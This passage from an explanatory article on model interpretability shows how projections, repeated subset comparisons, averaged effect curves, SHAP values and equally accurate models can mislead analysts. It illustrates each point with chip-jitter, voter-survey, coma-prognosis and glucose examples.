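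They then circled two smaller clusters among the patients with poor predictions. The tree again reached about 91%, this time splitting first on the skewness of the signal. The neurologist looked at a few recordings from each cluster but couldn't see the difference, because skewness has to be calculated. The network may have found two types of patient that doctors don't distinguish, or the gap between the clusters may be an artifact of the map. The study has no test that could distinguish these explanations.

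The accuracy figures are also less informative than they look. Nauta and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.4% for another tree, which uses 11 measurements that neurologists find easier to interpret. Their patient counts show that this tree put 437 of the 518 patients in the right group, which is also 84.4%, so they scored it on the same patients they used to build it. A tree this small cannot memorise 518 patients, so its accuracy might not fall much on new ones, although one of its five final groups has only 28 patients.

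Even high accuracy on new patients wouldn't prove that the clusters are real. Suppose the temperatures of 500 chips are spread evenly from 20 to 80 degrees, and an analyst circles the left and right halves of a map that happens to place the cooler chips on the left. The tree would split the chips at 50 degrees and almost always predict the correct half, even though the temperatures form one continuous range.

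A tree's failure to separate two groups is also hard to interpret. InterVENE found no tree that could separate patients correctly predicted to have a poor outcome from those who recovered despite that prediction. Nauta and colleagues conclude that patients with similar measurements can have different outcomes, and suggest a third category for cases where no safe prediction is possible. That category would be a sensible precaution, but a tree limited to three questions may miss a difference that depends on many measurements.

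### What a projection distorts

No flat map can preserve all the distances in a table with many columns. Four rows with three or more inputs can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat surface at most three points can. If we place the four rows at the corners of a square, two of the six distances are 41% longer than the others, even though all six are equal in the data.

*ActiVis* uses the projection method t-SNE, and InterVENE uses a similar one, UMAP. Both mainly keep each row close to its nearest neighbours. UMAP, for example, links each row to a set number of neighbours (10 in the coma study), then searches for a layout that keeps linked rows together. Nauta and colleagues warn that neither method preserves distances between clusters or the density of points well, and Sohns points out that the size of a t-SNE cluster has no meaning.

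Some visible clusters may be artefacts. Even random rows have nearest neighbours, and a method that pulls neighbours together can turn noise into clumps, especially if it considers only a few neighbours per row.

A map can also show no clusters when the table does contain distinct groups. Suppose a chip table has 41 irrelevant inputs, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one yes/no input that perfectly separates faulty chips from good ones. Two chips with the same yes/no value are typically about 2.61 apart, and two with different values about 2.80. The difference is only 7%, so a map of the inputs would probably mix the groups. A map of the activations might separate them if the network had learned to rely on the yes/no input.

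Sohns offers a partial remedy by outlining where each input's values fall on the map. The method divides an input's values into five ranges. For each range, it connects the points into triangles, removes every triangle with a side longer than a set limit, and outlines the rest. It draws points outside the outline larger to mark them as outliers. Where outlines for different ranges overlap, rows with different values have landed in the same place. The tool repeats the map for each input, and when the analyst circles a cluster on one map, it outlines the same rows on all the others.

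In a t-SNE map of 4,200 forest plots, the outlines for low elevation appeared at the top left and the bottom right. Someone looking only at the positions might have assumed that these two groups had little in common. The tool can also colour points by how well the map preserves their neighbourhoods. In a map of 40 countries, the colours showed that the neighbourhoods were accurate except around Luxembourg.

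The outlines make distortions easier to notice, but they don't move the points. A low limit on the length of triangle sides breaks the outlines into fragments, and a high one makes them overlap. Sohns shows 11 inputs at once and expects at least 16 to fit on a large screen, so an engineer with 42 inputs would have to choose which to show. Five scientists who tried the tool on their own data found it easy to understand, but Sohns didn't measure whether they read the maps correctly.

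### Fifty looks at noise

Suppose an engineer compares the jitter in 50 subsets with the jitter in the remaining rows, and none of the subsets really differs. A test at the 5% level gives each comparison a 5% chance of looking like a finding. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

On average, there would be 2.5 false findings. Ten comparisons already give a 40% chance of at least one.

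The chip table offers far more than 50 subsets. If the engineer divides each of the 42 inputs into five ranges, the number of possible conditions grows quickly:

| Inputs in the condition | Possible conditions | Expected to pass a 5% test by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | about 10 |
| 2 | 21,525 | about 1,080 |
| 3 | 1,435,000 | about 71,800 |

These subsets overlap, so the formula for independent comparisons doesn't apply, but the expected numbers in the last column still hold. The engineer would look at only a few of the subsets, but if the software chooses which ones to show first, all the subsets it searches count as comparisons too.

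People can also make comparisons without running a test. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) explain in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* that viewers compare each chart with a mental image of what they're looking for, such as a trend or an unusual pattern. Even charts they glance at and dismiss therefore count as comparisons.

Zgraggen and colleagues tested this with artificial data, so they knew which patterns were real. Participants explored the data freely in an interactive tool and reported any observations they considered reliable. The researchers translated each observation into a statement they could check, such as "the average age is 50". More than 60% of the observations were false.

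That figure depends on the task. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with an experiment by Battle and Heer, whose participants answered specific questions using Tableau, a commercial charting program. At most 25% of those answers were wrong. Battle and Heer suggest that their participants were more skilled and their questions more focused. The first figure is also the share of volunteered findings that were false, while the second is the share of set questions that people got wrong. An analyst browsing subsets without a specific question is closer to the first experiment.

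Sarma and colleagues also object that Zgraggen's participants had no reason to be cautious and saw no indication of uncertainty in the charts. In their online experiment, participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, one for each sales region, and earned points for correctly deciding which regions were profitable on average. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the region's 200 stores. Some participants saw only the individual stores as dots, while others saw a 50% confidence interval or a curve of the likely average.

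Participants who saw only points did worse than a rule that tests each chart separately without adjusting for the number of charts. Those who saw intervals or curves did better than this rule but worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The procedure sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce each result, from smallest to largest. Each p-value's threshold is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05 (or another chosen limit). The procedure finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and accepts every result up to that point. With 20 charts, a single strong result needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, while the weakest of ten strong results needs one of at most 0.025.

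Both experiments used charts of data, with no model involved. Tools that also rank units or inputs add an automatic search to the user's own, so the risk of false findings could be higher. Clear displays of uncertainty help, but Sarma's results suggest they can't replace a formal correction.

Applying a correction requires knowing how many comparisons the analyst made. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for all of them, including those that led to no finding, worked about as well as checking the findings on separate data. But comparisons are hard to count when charts are linked. If an engineer selects one bar and 41 other histograms change, it isn't obvious whether that is one comparison or 41. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) treats exploration as statistical testing and distinguishes comparisons within one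 view from those between views.

### Checking a subset on held-out rows

Visual Neural Decomposition uses the same rows for exploration and checking. It trains the network on all the rows, displays the error on those rows, and counts a filter's matches among them. With 42 inputs and 20 hidden units, the network has 880 parameters to fit 2,049 rows, so it can learn some of the noise. The displayed error may then be low, with no sign that the network has fitted noise.

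The filter count is correct for the table but is a biased forecast for new chips, because the analyst adjusted the filter until the count looked good. The percentages from the voter survey have the same weakness.

The bias matters most for small subsets. About 18% of the chip rows are above the jitter limit, so a filter unrelated to jitter that matches six rows has about a 1 in 29,000 chance (0.18⁶) of matching only rows above it. But there are 1.4 million possible conditions on three inputs, and if each matched six rows, about 49 would contain only high-jitter rows by chance. The filter for unit 6 matches 137 rows above the limit and one below. If the rows are independent measurements, a search of this size could not plausibly produce that result by chance.

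Held-out rows would solve most of this problem. Before training, the engineer could set aside a third of the table (683 rows) and use the other 1,366 to train the network, read the cards and adjust the filters. The engineer would then write down the final filter and count its matches in the held-out rows.

Suppose a filter matches 60 of the rows used for exploring, and 48 of them (80%) are above the limit. About 30 held-out rows should also match. If around 24 of those are above the limit, the pattern has held up. If only five or six are, the share is no higher than in the whole table, and the pattern was probably noise. Many real patterns will fall in between, because a search favours subsets in which chance has exaggerated a real effect.

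The held-out rows provide a clean test only once. If the engineer changes the filter after seeing the result, those rows have become part of the search. Checking ten filters also requires a stricter significance level for each, such as 0.5% instead of 5%. Rows from the same test run should all go into the same part, because held-out rows that nearly copy the exploring rows would make the check too easy.

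A common alternative is to divide the table into five parts and hold out each in turn. This works for checking the network's error, because software can repeat its search from scratch each time. It is unsuitable for checking a pattern that a person found, because an engineer who has seen a promising filter can't forget it.

The same kind of split would work for the other tools. In the coma study, for example, Nauta and colleagues could have built the trees on two-thirds of the patients and scored them on the rest. But very small groups would still be a problem, because a split would leave only about four of the 11 chip rows with extreme jitter for checking, too few to replace new measurements.

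## When does a pattern in a subset fail for the whole data?

A pattern can hold up on held-out rows and still mislead someone who applies it outside its subset. Visual Neural Decomposition gives an example from a survey of 4,913 registered voters. Knittel and colleagues trained the network on 67 variables, after switching off those tied to particular parties or politicians. One card led them to a five-condition filter that selected women who were concerned about climate change, expected the Trump administration's trade policies to help the economy, thought Black Americans had at least as many advantages as white Americans, and were sure they had voted in 2016. Of this group, 84% said they had voted for Trump.

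In the whole survey, 33.1% voted for Trump. The share was 29.8% among all women and 20.4% among everyone concerned about climate change. Each of these two conditions alone is therefore associated with a below-average Trump vote, yet the women who meet all five conditions voted for Trump at two and a half times the average rate.

### What the 84% supports

The paper doesn't give the group's size, but its other figures imply it. The survey included 1,625 Trump voters, and Trump voters made up 29.7% of the respondents outside the group. The group must therefore contain about 300 women, or 6% of the respondents, and about 16% of the Trump voters.

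| Sentence | Do the figures support it? |
|---|---|
| In this survey, 84% of the women who met the other four conditions said they had voted for Trump. | Yes |
| Most women concerned about climate change voted for Trump. | No, this leaves out three conditions |
| People concerned about climate change were more likely than others to vote for Trump. | No, they were less likely |
| Most Trump voters were like these women. | No, about one in six was |
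| Among women with these other views, concern about climate change went with voting for Trump. | The figures can't settle it |

This group doesn't support the last sentence, the most tempting one, because every woman in it is concerned about climate change, which leaves nobody to compare them with. Women who shared their other views but were unconcerned might have voted for Trump at a rate of 95%, or of 60%. If the rate was 95%, concern went with fewer Trump votes here too, as in the whole survey. Knittel and colleagues conclude that a combination of variables can correlate with the target much more strongly than the variables do individually, and sometimes in the opposite direction. That is true of the combination as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any one variable's correlation has changed direction.

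Selecting only respondents who were sure they had voted raises Trump's share for a reason unrelated to political views. The survey had 1,159 respondents who named neither Trump nor Clinton, and some of them presumably hadn't voted. If the selection removed all of them and nobody else, Trump's share would rise from 33.1% to 43.3%. The subset's 84% would still be far higher, but the gap would shrink from about 51 points to 41.

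Knittel and colleagues also mapped all the respondents with three projection methods, and the women didn't form a cluster on any of the maps. The paper presents this as an advantage of the cards, since an analyst looking for clusters would have missed the group. It is also a reason not to treat the women as a distinct type of voter, although a flat map can hide a real group. The women share five answers and may have little in common across the other sixty or so variables.

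### Three explanations for the same contrast

Filtering rows can change how a column relates to other columns. *Adaptive Contextualization* warns that people who select rows by a few variables often don't notice the resulting bias in the many other variables. In the voter survey, people concerned about climate change probably tended to dislike Trump's trade policies, so keeping only respondents who liked them removes most of the concerned people who voted against him.

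Suppose a hypothetical survey covers 1,000 voters, half of them concerned about climate change. Of the 500 unconcerned voters, 400 approve of the trade policies, compared with only 100 of the 500 concerned voters. The table shows Trump's share of the vote in three versions of this survey:

| Group | Same direction throughout | Interaction | Simpson's paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, unconcerned | 90% | 70% | 75% |
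| Approve, concerned | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Disapprove, unconcerned | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Disapprove, concerned | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All unconcerned | 76% | 62% | 61% |
| All concerned | 24% | 24% | 24% |

In every version, Trump gets 80% among concerned approvers and 24% among all concerned voters. An analyst who has only these two figures, as in the real case, can't tell the versions apart.

In the first version, concern lowers Trump's share by 10 points among both approvers and disapprovers, so nothing reverses. The 80% is high because approval matters much more than concern does.

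The second version has an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Concern raises the share by 10 points among approvers and lowers it by 20 among disapprovers, so no single figure for the effect of concern is right for both groups.

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship has the same direction in every subgroup but the opposite direction in the whole data. Here concern raises the share voting for Trump by 5 points both among voters who approve of the trade policies and among those who disapprove, so concern and opinion on trade don't interact. Yet concerned voters as a whole are 37 points less likely to have voted for Trump. The reversal occurs only because most concerned voters disapprove of the policies and most unconcerned voters approve. If half of the concerned voters and half of the unconcerned voters had approved, the reversal would disappear, with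 shares of 45% for concerned voters and 40% for unconcerned ones.

Two correct displays of the third version would seem to contradict each other. A histogram of the real rows would show Trump's share falling from 61% to 24% as concern about the climate rises. A partial dependence plot of an accurate model would rise by 5 points, because it changes each voter's concern but keeps their view on trade fixed. The histogram is better for guessing how someone voted if we know only their concern about the climate. If we also know their view on trade, the 5-point rise is the relevant figure.

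### When the pattern is wider than the subset

An analyst can also make the reverse mistake of thinking a pattern is specific to a subset when it holds much more widely. *Avoiding Drill-down Fallacies with VisPilot* (Lee, Dev and colleagues, 2019) calls this the drill-down fallacy, after the practice of drilling down into data by adding one filter at a time.

In the first version of the hypothetical survey, an analyst might filter for concerned voters and find that 24% voted for Trump, then add a filter for approval of the trade policies and see the share rise to 80%. That is slightly below the 88% among all approvers. An analyst who saw only the two filtered results could easily report concerned approvers as an unusual source of Trump support.

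*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020) attributes this error to the order of the filters. If the analyst starts with a less relevant variable, the more relevant one appears to matter only within the remaining rows. Filtering by approval first would have raised the share from 50% to 88%, and then adding the concern filter would have lowered it to 80%. The chip engineer could make the same mistake by blaming jitter on heat only at low voltage, when heat causes it at every voltage. A fix for only the low-voltage chips would leave the rest faulty.

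Lee and colleagues' tool, VisPilot, guides analysts along sequences of filters chosen to avoid this. In their user study, people predicted charts they hadn't seen more accurately with VisPilot than with other exploration tools. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026), which uses a language model to choose the filters, describes research on such techniques as still at a relatively early stage.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

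A chart of the whole table can mislead in its own way. Take a model with two inputs, where x₁ runs from −1 to 1 and x₂ is 1 in half of the rows and 0 in the other half, whatever the value of x₁:

f = x₁ when x₂ = 1, and f = −x₁ when x₂ = 0

At any value z, the height of the partial dependence curve is

PD(z) = ½z + ½(−z) = 0

The curve is flat, although changing x₁ changes the prediction in every row. An accumulated local effects plot would be flat too.

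The average can mislead even when the two groups differ in size. If x₂ were 1 in 60% of the rows, the curve would have a slope of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An analyst would see a gentle rise, but the prediction would rise five times as steeply in those rows and fall just as steeply in the rest.

An importance score can reveal the problem. In the version with equal halves, the average prediction stays at 0 when only one input is known, so SHAP divides each prediction equally between x₁ and x₂. Averaging the SHAP values without their signs would therefore show x₁ as important. If an input has a high importance score but a flat curve, opposite effects may be cancelling out.

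Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with boosted trees trained on 1,000 artificial rows. The target changed linearly with one input, with a slope of 5 when a second input was zero or more and -5 when it was negative. The partial dependence curve for the first input was nearly flat, although a scatter plot of the data showed that the input mattered. The curves for individual rows split into rising and falling lines.

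Goldstein and colleagues found a milder case in the Boston housing data, using a random forest. The average curve suggested that the age of an area's houses hardly affected the predicted price, or perhaps lowered it slightly. But the individual curves showed that age raised the prediction in some areas and lowered it in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that age tended to raise the prediction in areas with larger homes and lower it in areas with smaller ones.

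An average that describes most rows well can still be wrong for one of them. In the Titanic example from Kaur and colleagues, the model still predicted survival for a first-class passenger at age 70, despite the average effect of age.

Class could have this effect in two ways. Age may matter less in first class, which would be an interaction. Or age may matter equally in every class, but the first-class passenger's score starts too far above the cut-off for the edit to change the prediction. For example, if the cut-off was 0.5 and the extra years took 0.2 off every score, a first-class passenger would drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and the prediction would stay the same, while a third-class passenger would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 and the prediction would flip. The final yes or no alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the scores before and after the edit would.

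### How readers generalise from single cases

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied what people conclude about a whole model from explanations of single rows. The model was a random forest that predicted loan applicants' risk of default from seven columns. Participants saw 16 applicants at a time in a table, with each cell shaded by its SHAP value. They could also view other applicants or enter an invented one. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list worked with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, nearly all with degrees, worked alone.

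Participants rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. These are the average ratings:

| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

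On the eight-question test, the moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The crowd workers' ratings barely changed until the workers saw their scores, and then fell below their level before any explanation.

Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of devices and phenomena lower once they had to explain them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) describes it as the key bias behind misread explanations of AI models.

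People in the study felt they understood the model considerably better than they could predict its output. The test was demanding, though, since most questions asked for the correct fifth of the risk scale. The study also doesn't show that SHAP made anyone's understanding worse, because everyone saw the explanations before taking the test.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how generalising went wrong. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other columns, then found an applicant who didn't fit. Some participants remembered rules based on a few columns, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, and overlooked other columns that also mattered. Some said it was hard to know when to generalise from an unusual case.

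One possible remedy is to explain the whole model instead of a single prediction. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of explanation on 49 lay readers, using small decision trees that predicted patients' risk of heart disease. The local explanation described in words one patient's path through the tree. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a prediction of high risk and pointed out which one applied to the patient. Readers then marked which of the patient's details mattered to the prediction.

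| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of details marked wrongly | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Felt they knew how the model would treat another patient (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Readers made more errors with the global explanations, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they had more to find. The correct answer for a global explanation was every detail used in the tree, rather than only the details on one path, as it was for a local explanation. Readers given a global explanation may also have named only the details that mattered for the patient they were considering.

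The second row shows that readers who had seen one patient's path felt about as able to predict the model's behaviour for another patient as they did after reading all the high-risk rules. Yet a single path gives little information about patients who branch off early. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't ask readers to make such predictions, so the ratings measure only their confidence.

A chart of one row or subset leaves out the rest of the table, and readers may be more likely to wrongly assume that its pattern holds for the whole table when the explanation feels easy. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but misjudged what was left out.

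### Checking how far a pattern extends

The first check is to compare the subset with its complement, all the other rows. For the chip filter on unit 6, 137 of the 138 rows have high jitter, but so do about 233 of the 1,911 rows in the complement, or 12%. In the voter survey, the complement should include only people who were sure they had voted, because non-voters would lower the share in the comparison group and make the women look more unusual than they are.

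The analyst can remove conditions one at a time to see which ones matter, which a comparison with the complement doesn't show. In the first version of the hypothetical survey, the share is 80% among concerned approvers. Removing the condition on concern raises it to 88%, and removing the condition on approval lowers it to 24%, so approval accounts for the high share. The analyst can also reverse a condition. The share is 90% among unconcerned approvers, which shows directly that concern lowers the share among approvers. For the real group of women, five such reversals would settle the question left open by the published figures, if each comparison group were large enough.

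Removing conditions one at a time can fail when two columns carry nearly the same information. If a condition on either column selects the same rows, dropping just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The analyst then has to drop both together.

These checks count real rows, so they suit the engineer. The fraud investigator, who has to explain a model, can start by drawing a curve for each row instead of relying on the average. Shifting the curves to start at the same height, as Goldstein and colleagues do, helps because differences in level can hide differences in slope. The shifted curves coincide if the input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, so curves that fan out indicate an interaction.

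*REPID* (2022) points out that the curves don't show which other input is responsible. Colouring them by a second input works if the analyst guesses the right one, but *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that clear patterns are harder to find when the interactions are complex. *REPID* instead splits the data into groups with similar curves, then draws one average curve per group.

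The example with opposite slopes shows how software can choose the split. At x₁ = 1, half of the individual lines are at 1 and half at −1, so their variance around the flat average is 1. Splitting the rows by x₂ reduces the variance to 0 in both groups, and the two new averages have the correct slopes of 1 and −1. Splitting by an unrelated input would leave the variance at about 1. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, draws such regional curves and scores how much individual effects vary around each average. An analyst could use the score to decide which of 42 curves to examine first. But each regional curve is a local pattern, so it needs a label with its condition and the number of rows it covers. Trying many splits also raises the risk of false findings again.

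Another check tests for interactions across the whole model at once. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model predicts as well as the network, interactions probably matter little and SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If it predicts clearly worse, an analyst should be wary of SHAP values because they can't show whether inputs work together, as with the three earlier models that had identical attributions.

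Enouen and Liu tried this on two tables:

| Model | Bike rentals: error (lower is better) | Tree cover: accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.59% | 80.4% |
| Additive model, one curve per input | 17.4% | 72.4% |
| Additive model with interaction terms | 6.23% | 82.2% |

In the bike data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, because people travel at different times on weekends. A single curve for the hour would blend the two patterns. Adding a few interaction terms closed the gap with the network, and an analyst can draw each two-input term as a heat map. In the tree data, some soil types occur only at certain altitudes. The model with one curve per input couldn't represent the joint effect of soil type and altitude.

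Passing this test is less conclusive than failing it. When inputs are correlated, an additive model can match the network's accuracy while combining the inputs differently. Enouen and Liu also prove that, with correlated inputs, SHAP can blend the effects of several inputs even for a function that an additive model can represent exactly.

Accuracy is also an average over the whole table, so it can hide a local pattern. The 11 chips with extreme jitter are about 0.5% of the rows. If an interaction affected only those chips, an additive model could misclassify all of them and lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. To find such rows, the analyst can train the additive model to imitate the network's predictions and list the rows where the two disagree most.

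## Does a pattern in the model hold in the world?

A chart can be faithful to a network in every subset and still mislead an engineer about the chips. Suppose a network predicts jitter, and its curve for temperature slopes upward. Someone could take that one curve as support for three different claims:

| Claim about | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The network predicts more jitter when the temperature reading is higher. | Change the reading and run the network again |
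| The population | Among chips of this type, hotter ones have more jitter. | Measure new chips |
| Cause | Cooling a chip would reduce its jitter. | Cool some chips, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest |

The curve directly supports only the first claim. Suppose the laboratory tested its hottest chips on a bench with a noisy power supply, and the table has no column for the bench. Hotter chips in the table would then have more jitter, and the network would correctly predict this, but cooling the chips wouldn't reduce it. The second claim might also fail for chips tested in another laboratory.

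### Which Shapley values suit which claim?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that interventional Shapley values suit claims about the model, while conditional ones, which fill in only plausible feature values, suit claims about the data.

One of their examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model doesn't use body mass index, so the interventional value of that input is zero. The conditional value is not zero, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model does use. A chart of the conditional values correctly shows that body mass index carries information about the prediction, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the chart that the model relies on it.

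For loans, Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's most important inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the interventional values determined the order. This result is nearly true by definition, because in a logistic regression an input's interventional value is the amount by which the log odds change when the input moves to the average. The test also measures only predicted default, so an applicant who changed those inputs might get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

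Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. With either version, a claim about the model can't be read as a claim about cause.

### How often do researchers confuse the claims?

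*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) examined 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 77 of them (42.5%), the researchers treated explanations of a model as facts about the data. Among papers in leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

Human coders and a language model, GPT-5.2, classified the papers. The boundary between acceptable and mistaken wording isn't entirely clear, because the coding rules rate severity from 1 to 3 but at one point require a 4. Some researchers may also have written "income raises demand" as shorthand for "income raises the predicted demand", though their readers would still get the wrong claim.

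To see whether such conclusions would be correct, Ragodos and colleagues generated 81 data sets in which they knew the true effects. They trained several kinds of model, including neural networks, and compared the SHAP and LIME explanations with the truth in two respects, direction and strength. If βⱼ is the true effect of input j and eⱼ is the effect an analyst reads from the explanation, simple versions of the two scores are

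direction = share of inputs for which eⱼ and βⱼ have the same sign

strength = correlation between the sizes |eⱼ| and |βⱼ|

Suppose the true effects of three inputs are 3, 2 and −1, and an explanation estimates them as 2.5, 2.2 and 0.3. The strength score is high, at 0.92, but the direction score is only two-thirds. An analyst would rank the inputs correctly but would report that the third raises the target when it lowers it.

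Ragodos and colleagues sorted models into groups by accuracy and found that high accuracy was necessary for good alignment with the truth but didn't guarantee it. They used only XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, so the comparison doesn't directly show how accuracy and alignment are related in neural networks. They attribute poor alignment partly to correlated inputs. Each of their simulated data sets had only one correlated pair, whereas a real table may have dozens, so the simulations could understate the problem.

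### Equally good models with different stories

In the earlier comparison of x₁ + x₂ with 2x₁, the two inputs were always equal. Real columns are rarely exact copies, but a strong correlation is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, the inputs and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the inputs is 0.99. Three models would perform as follows on new rows:

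| Model | Variation explained | Apparent effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 79.9% | +1 |
| 2x₁ | 79.5% | 0 |
| 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 79.0% | −0.5 |

The third model has the wrong direction for x₂, but the share of variation it explains is less than one percentage point below the true model's. On a small test set, it could easily score higher than the true model.

Models that predict about equally well while using the inputs differently form a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" to machine learning in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error of any model under consideration and ε is a tolerance, the set is

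R = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

With a tolerance of one percentage point of variation, all three models in the table belong to the set. Ragodos and colleagues see these sets as the other reason for the failures they found, because choosing the most accurate model doesn't determine which explanation results.

Nobody can list every good neural network, so researchers train many and keep those that perform close to the best. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting on three tables. Each row held 617 sound measurements of a spoken letter in the first table, 64 pixel values of a handwritten digit in the second, and 21 points on an artificial wave in the third. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training rows, which units were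 randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three at once.

They then took pairs of good networks that predicted the same class for the same row and compared which inputs had the highest attributions. If two networks share three of their top five inputs, for example, the overlap is 0.6. Changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and changing everything gave similar results. Four attribution methods showed the same broad pattern. As in the bus survey, retraining can change which columns seem important as well as the hidden units.

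The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much they disagreed. Changing only the order of the rows usually produced more networks close to the best, but those networks agreed more with one another. The three tables also differ from a typical business table. Neighbouring pixels or sound measurements often carry similar information, so different networks can easily rely on different ones. A table with fewer correlated columns might produce more stable explanations.

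### Agreement as a diagnostic

Equally good models can produce different explanations, but an analyst can at least check whether they do. Ragodos and colleagues propose training several models with similar accuracy, explaining each with the same method and measuring how well the explanations agree. In their simulations, agreement had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with strength alignment, so it accounted for roughly half or a little more of the variation in how well the strengths matched the truth.

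The correlation was weak for direction, which is a serious limitation because the direction of an effect is often the first thing an analyst reports. Averaging the explanations isn't a dependable solution, since the study's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether it improves the direction of SHAP values.

Models can show the same pattern because they share a bias. Many training methods add a penalty for the sum of the squared weights. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same predictions as weights of 2 and 0, but the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Every linear model trained this way would give x₁ and x₂ equal weights, even if only x₁ affects the target, so repeating the training a hundred times would not reveal the error. Adding another type of model, such as boosted trees, makes a shared bias easier to detect but can't rule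 it out.

The chip engineer could run the check by setting aside some rows and choosing a tolerance before looking at any explanations. The engineer could then train 100 networks with different starting weights and keep those within the tolerance on the rows set aside. Ten networks would give only a rough estimate of the share that are good enough. When Apicella and colleagues resampled their results, that estimate typically had a standard deviation of 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. Training took seconds in Knittel and colleagues' use cases, so training 100 such networks is practical.

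The engineer would then calculate SHAP values for each remaining network, using the same rows and baseline, and record the five most important inputs and whether higher values of each input raise or lower the prediction. Two random selections of five inputs from 42 would share 0.6 inputs on average, so an overlap of four would be far above chance. For example, temperature might be among the top five in 91 of 96 good networks, and higher temperatures might raise the prediction in 88 of them. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of frequency, or a standard deviation, alongside any average attribution. They also advise treating rows as uncertain when good models disagree on them.

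Retraining on the same rows tests only part of the uncertainty. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that the set of good models can change when researchers resample the data. In one resample of a table, an input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them didn't rely on it at all. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made the input look essential to all of them. The engineer should therefore resample the table's rows with replacement and repeat the training on each sample. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends combining the results from all the samples and good models into one distribution per input, which is much more stable than a score from a single model.

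A pretrained model such as TabPFN has no starting weights to change, but the engineer can vary the labelled rows supplied as context.

### When every good model agrees

In some cases, all accurate models agree, and their explanations still invite a false conclusion. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is

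G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Whatever people eat for breakfast, 15% of them have diabetes. Now take two patients with the same reading of 125:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 100 | 20 |
| Expected reading without diabetes | 125 | 93 |
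| Expected reading with diabetes | 165 | 133 |
| Probability of diabetes | 0.006% | 96% |

Only the first patient's breakfast fully accounts for the reading. An accurate model must therefore predict a lower risk after a larger breakfast, and a hundred retrained networks would do the same. Given only the reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 7%. Breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes, so its conditional Shapley value is half the change from 7% to the final probability. That is about −4 percentage points for the first patient and +44 for the second.

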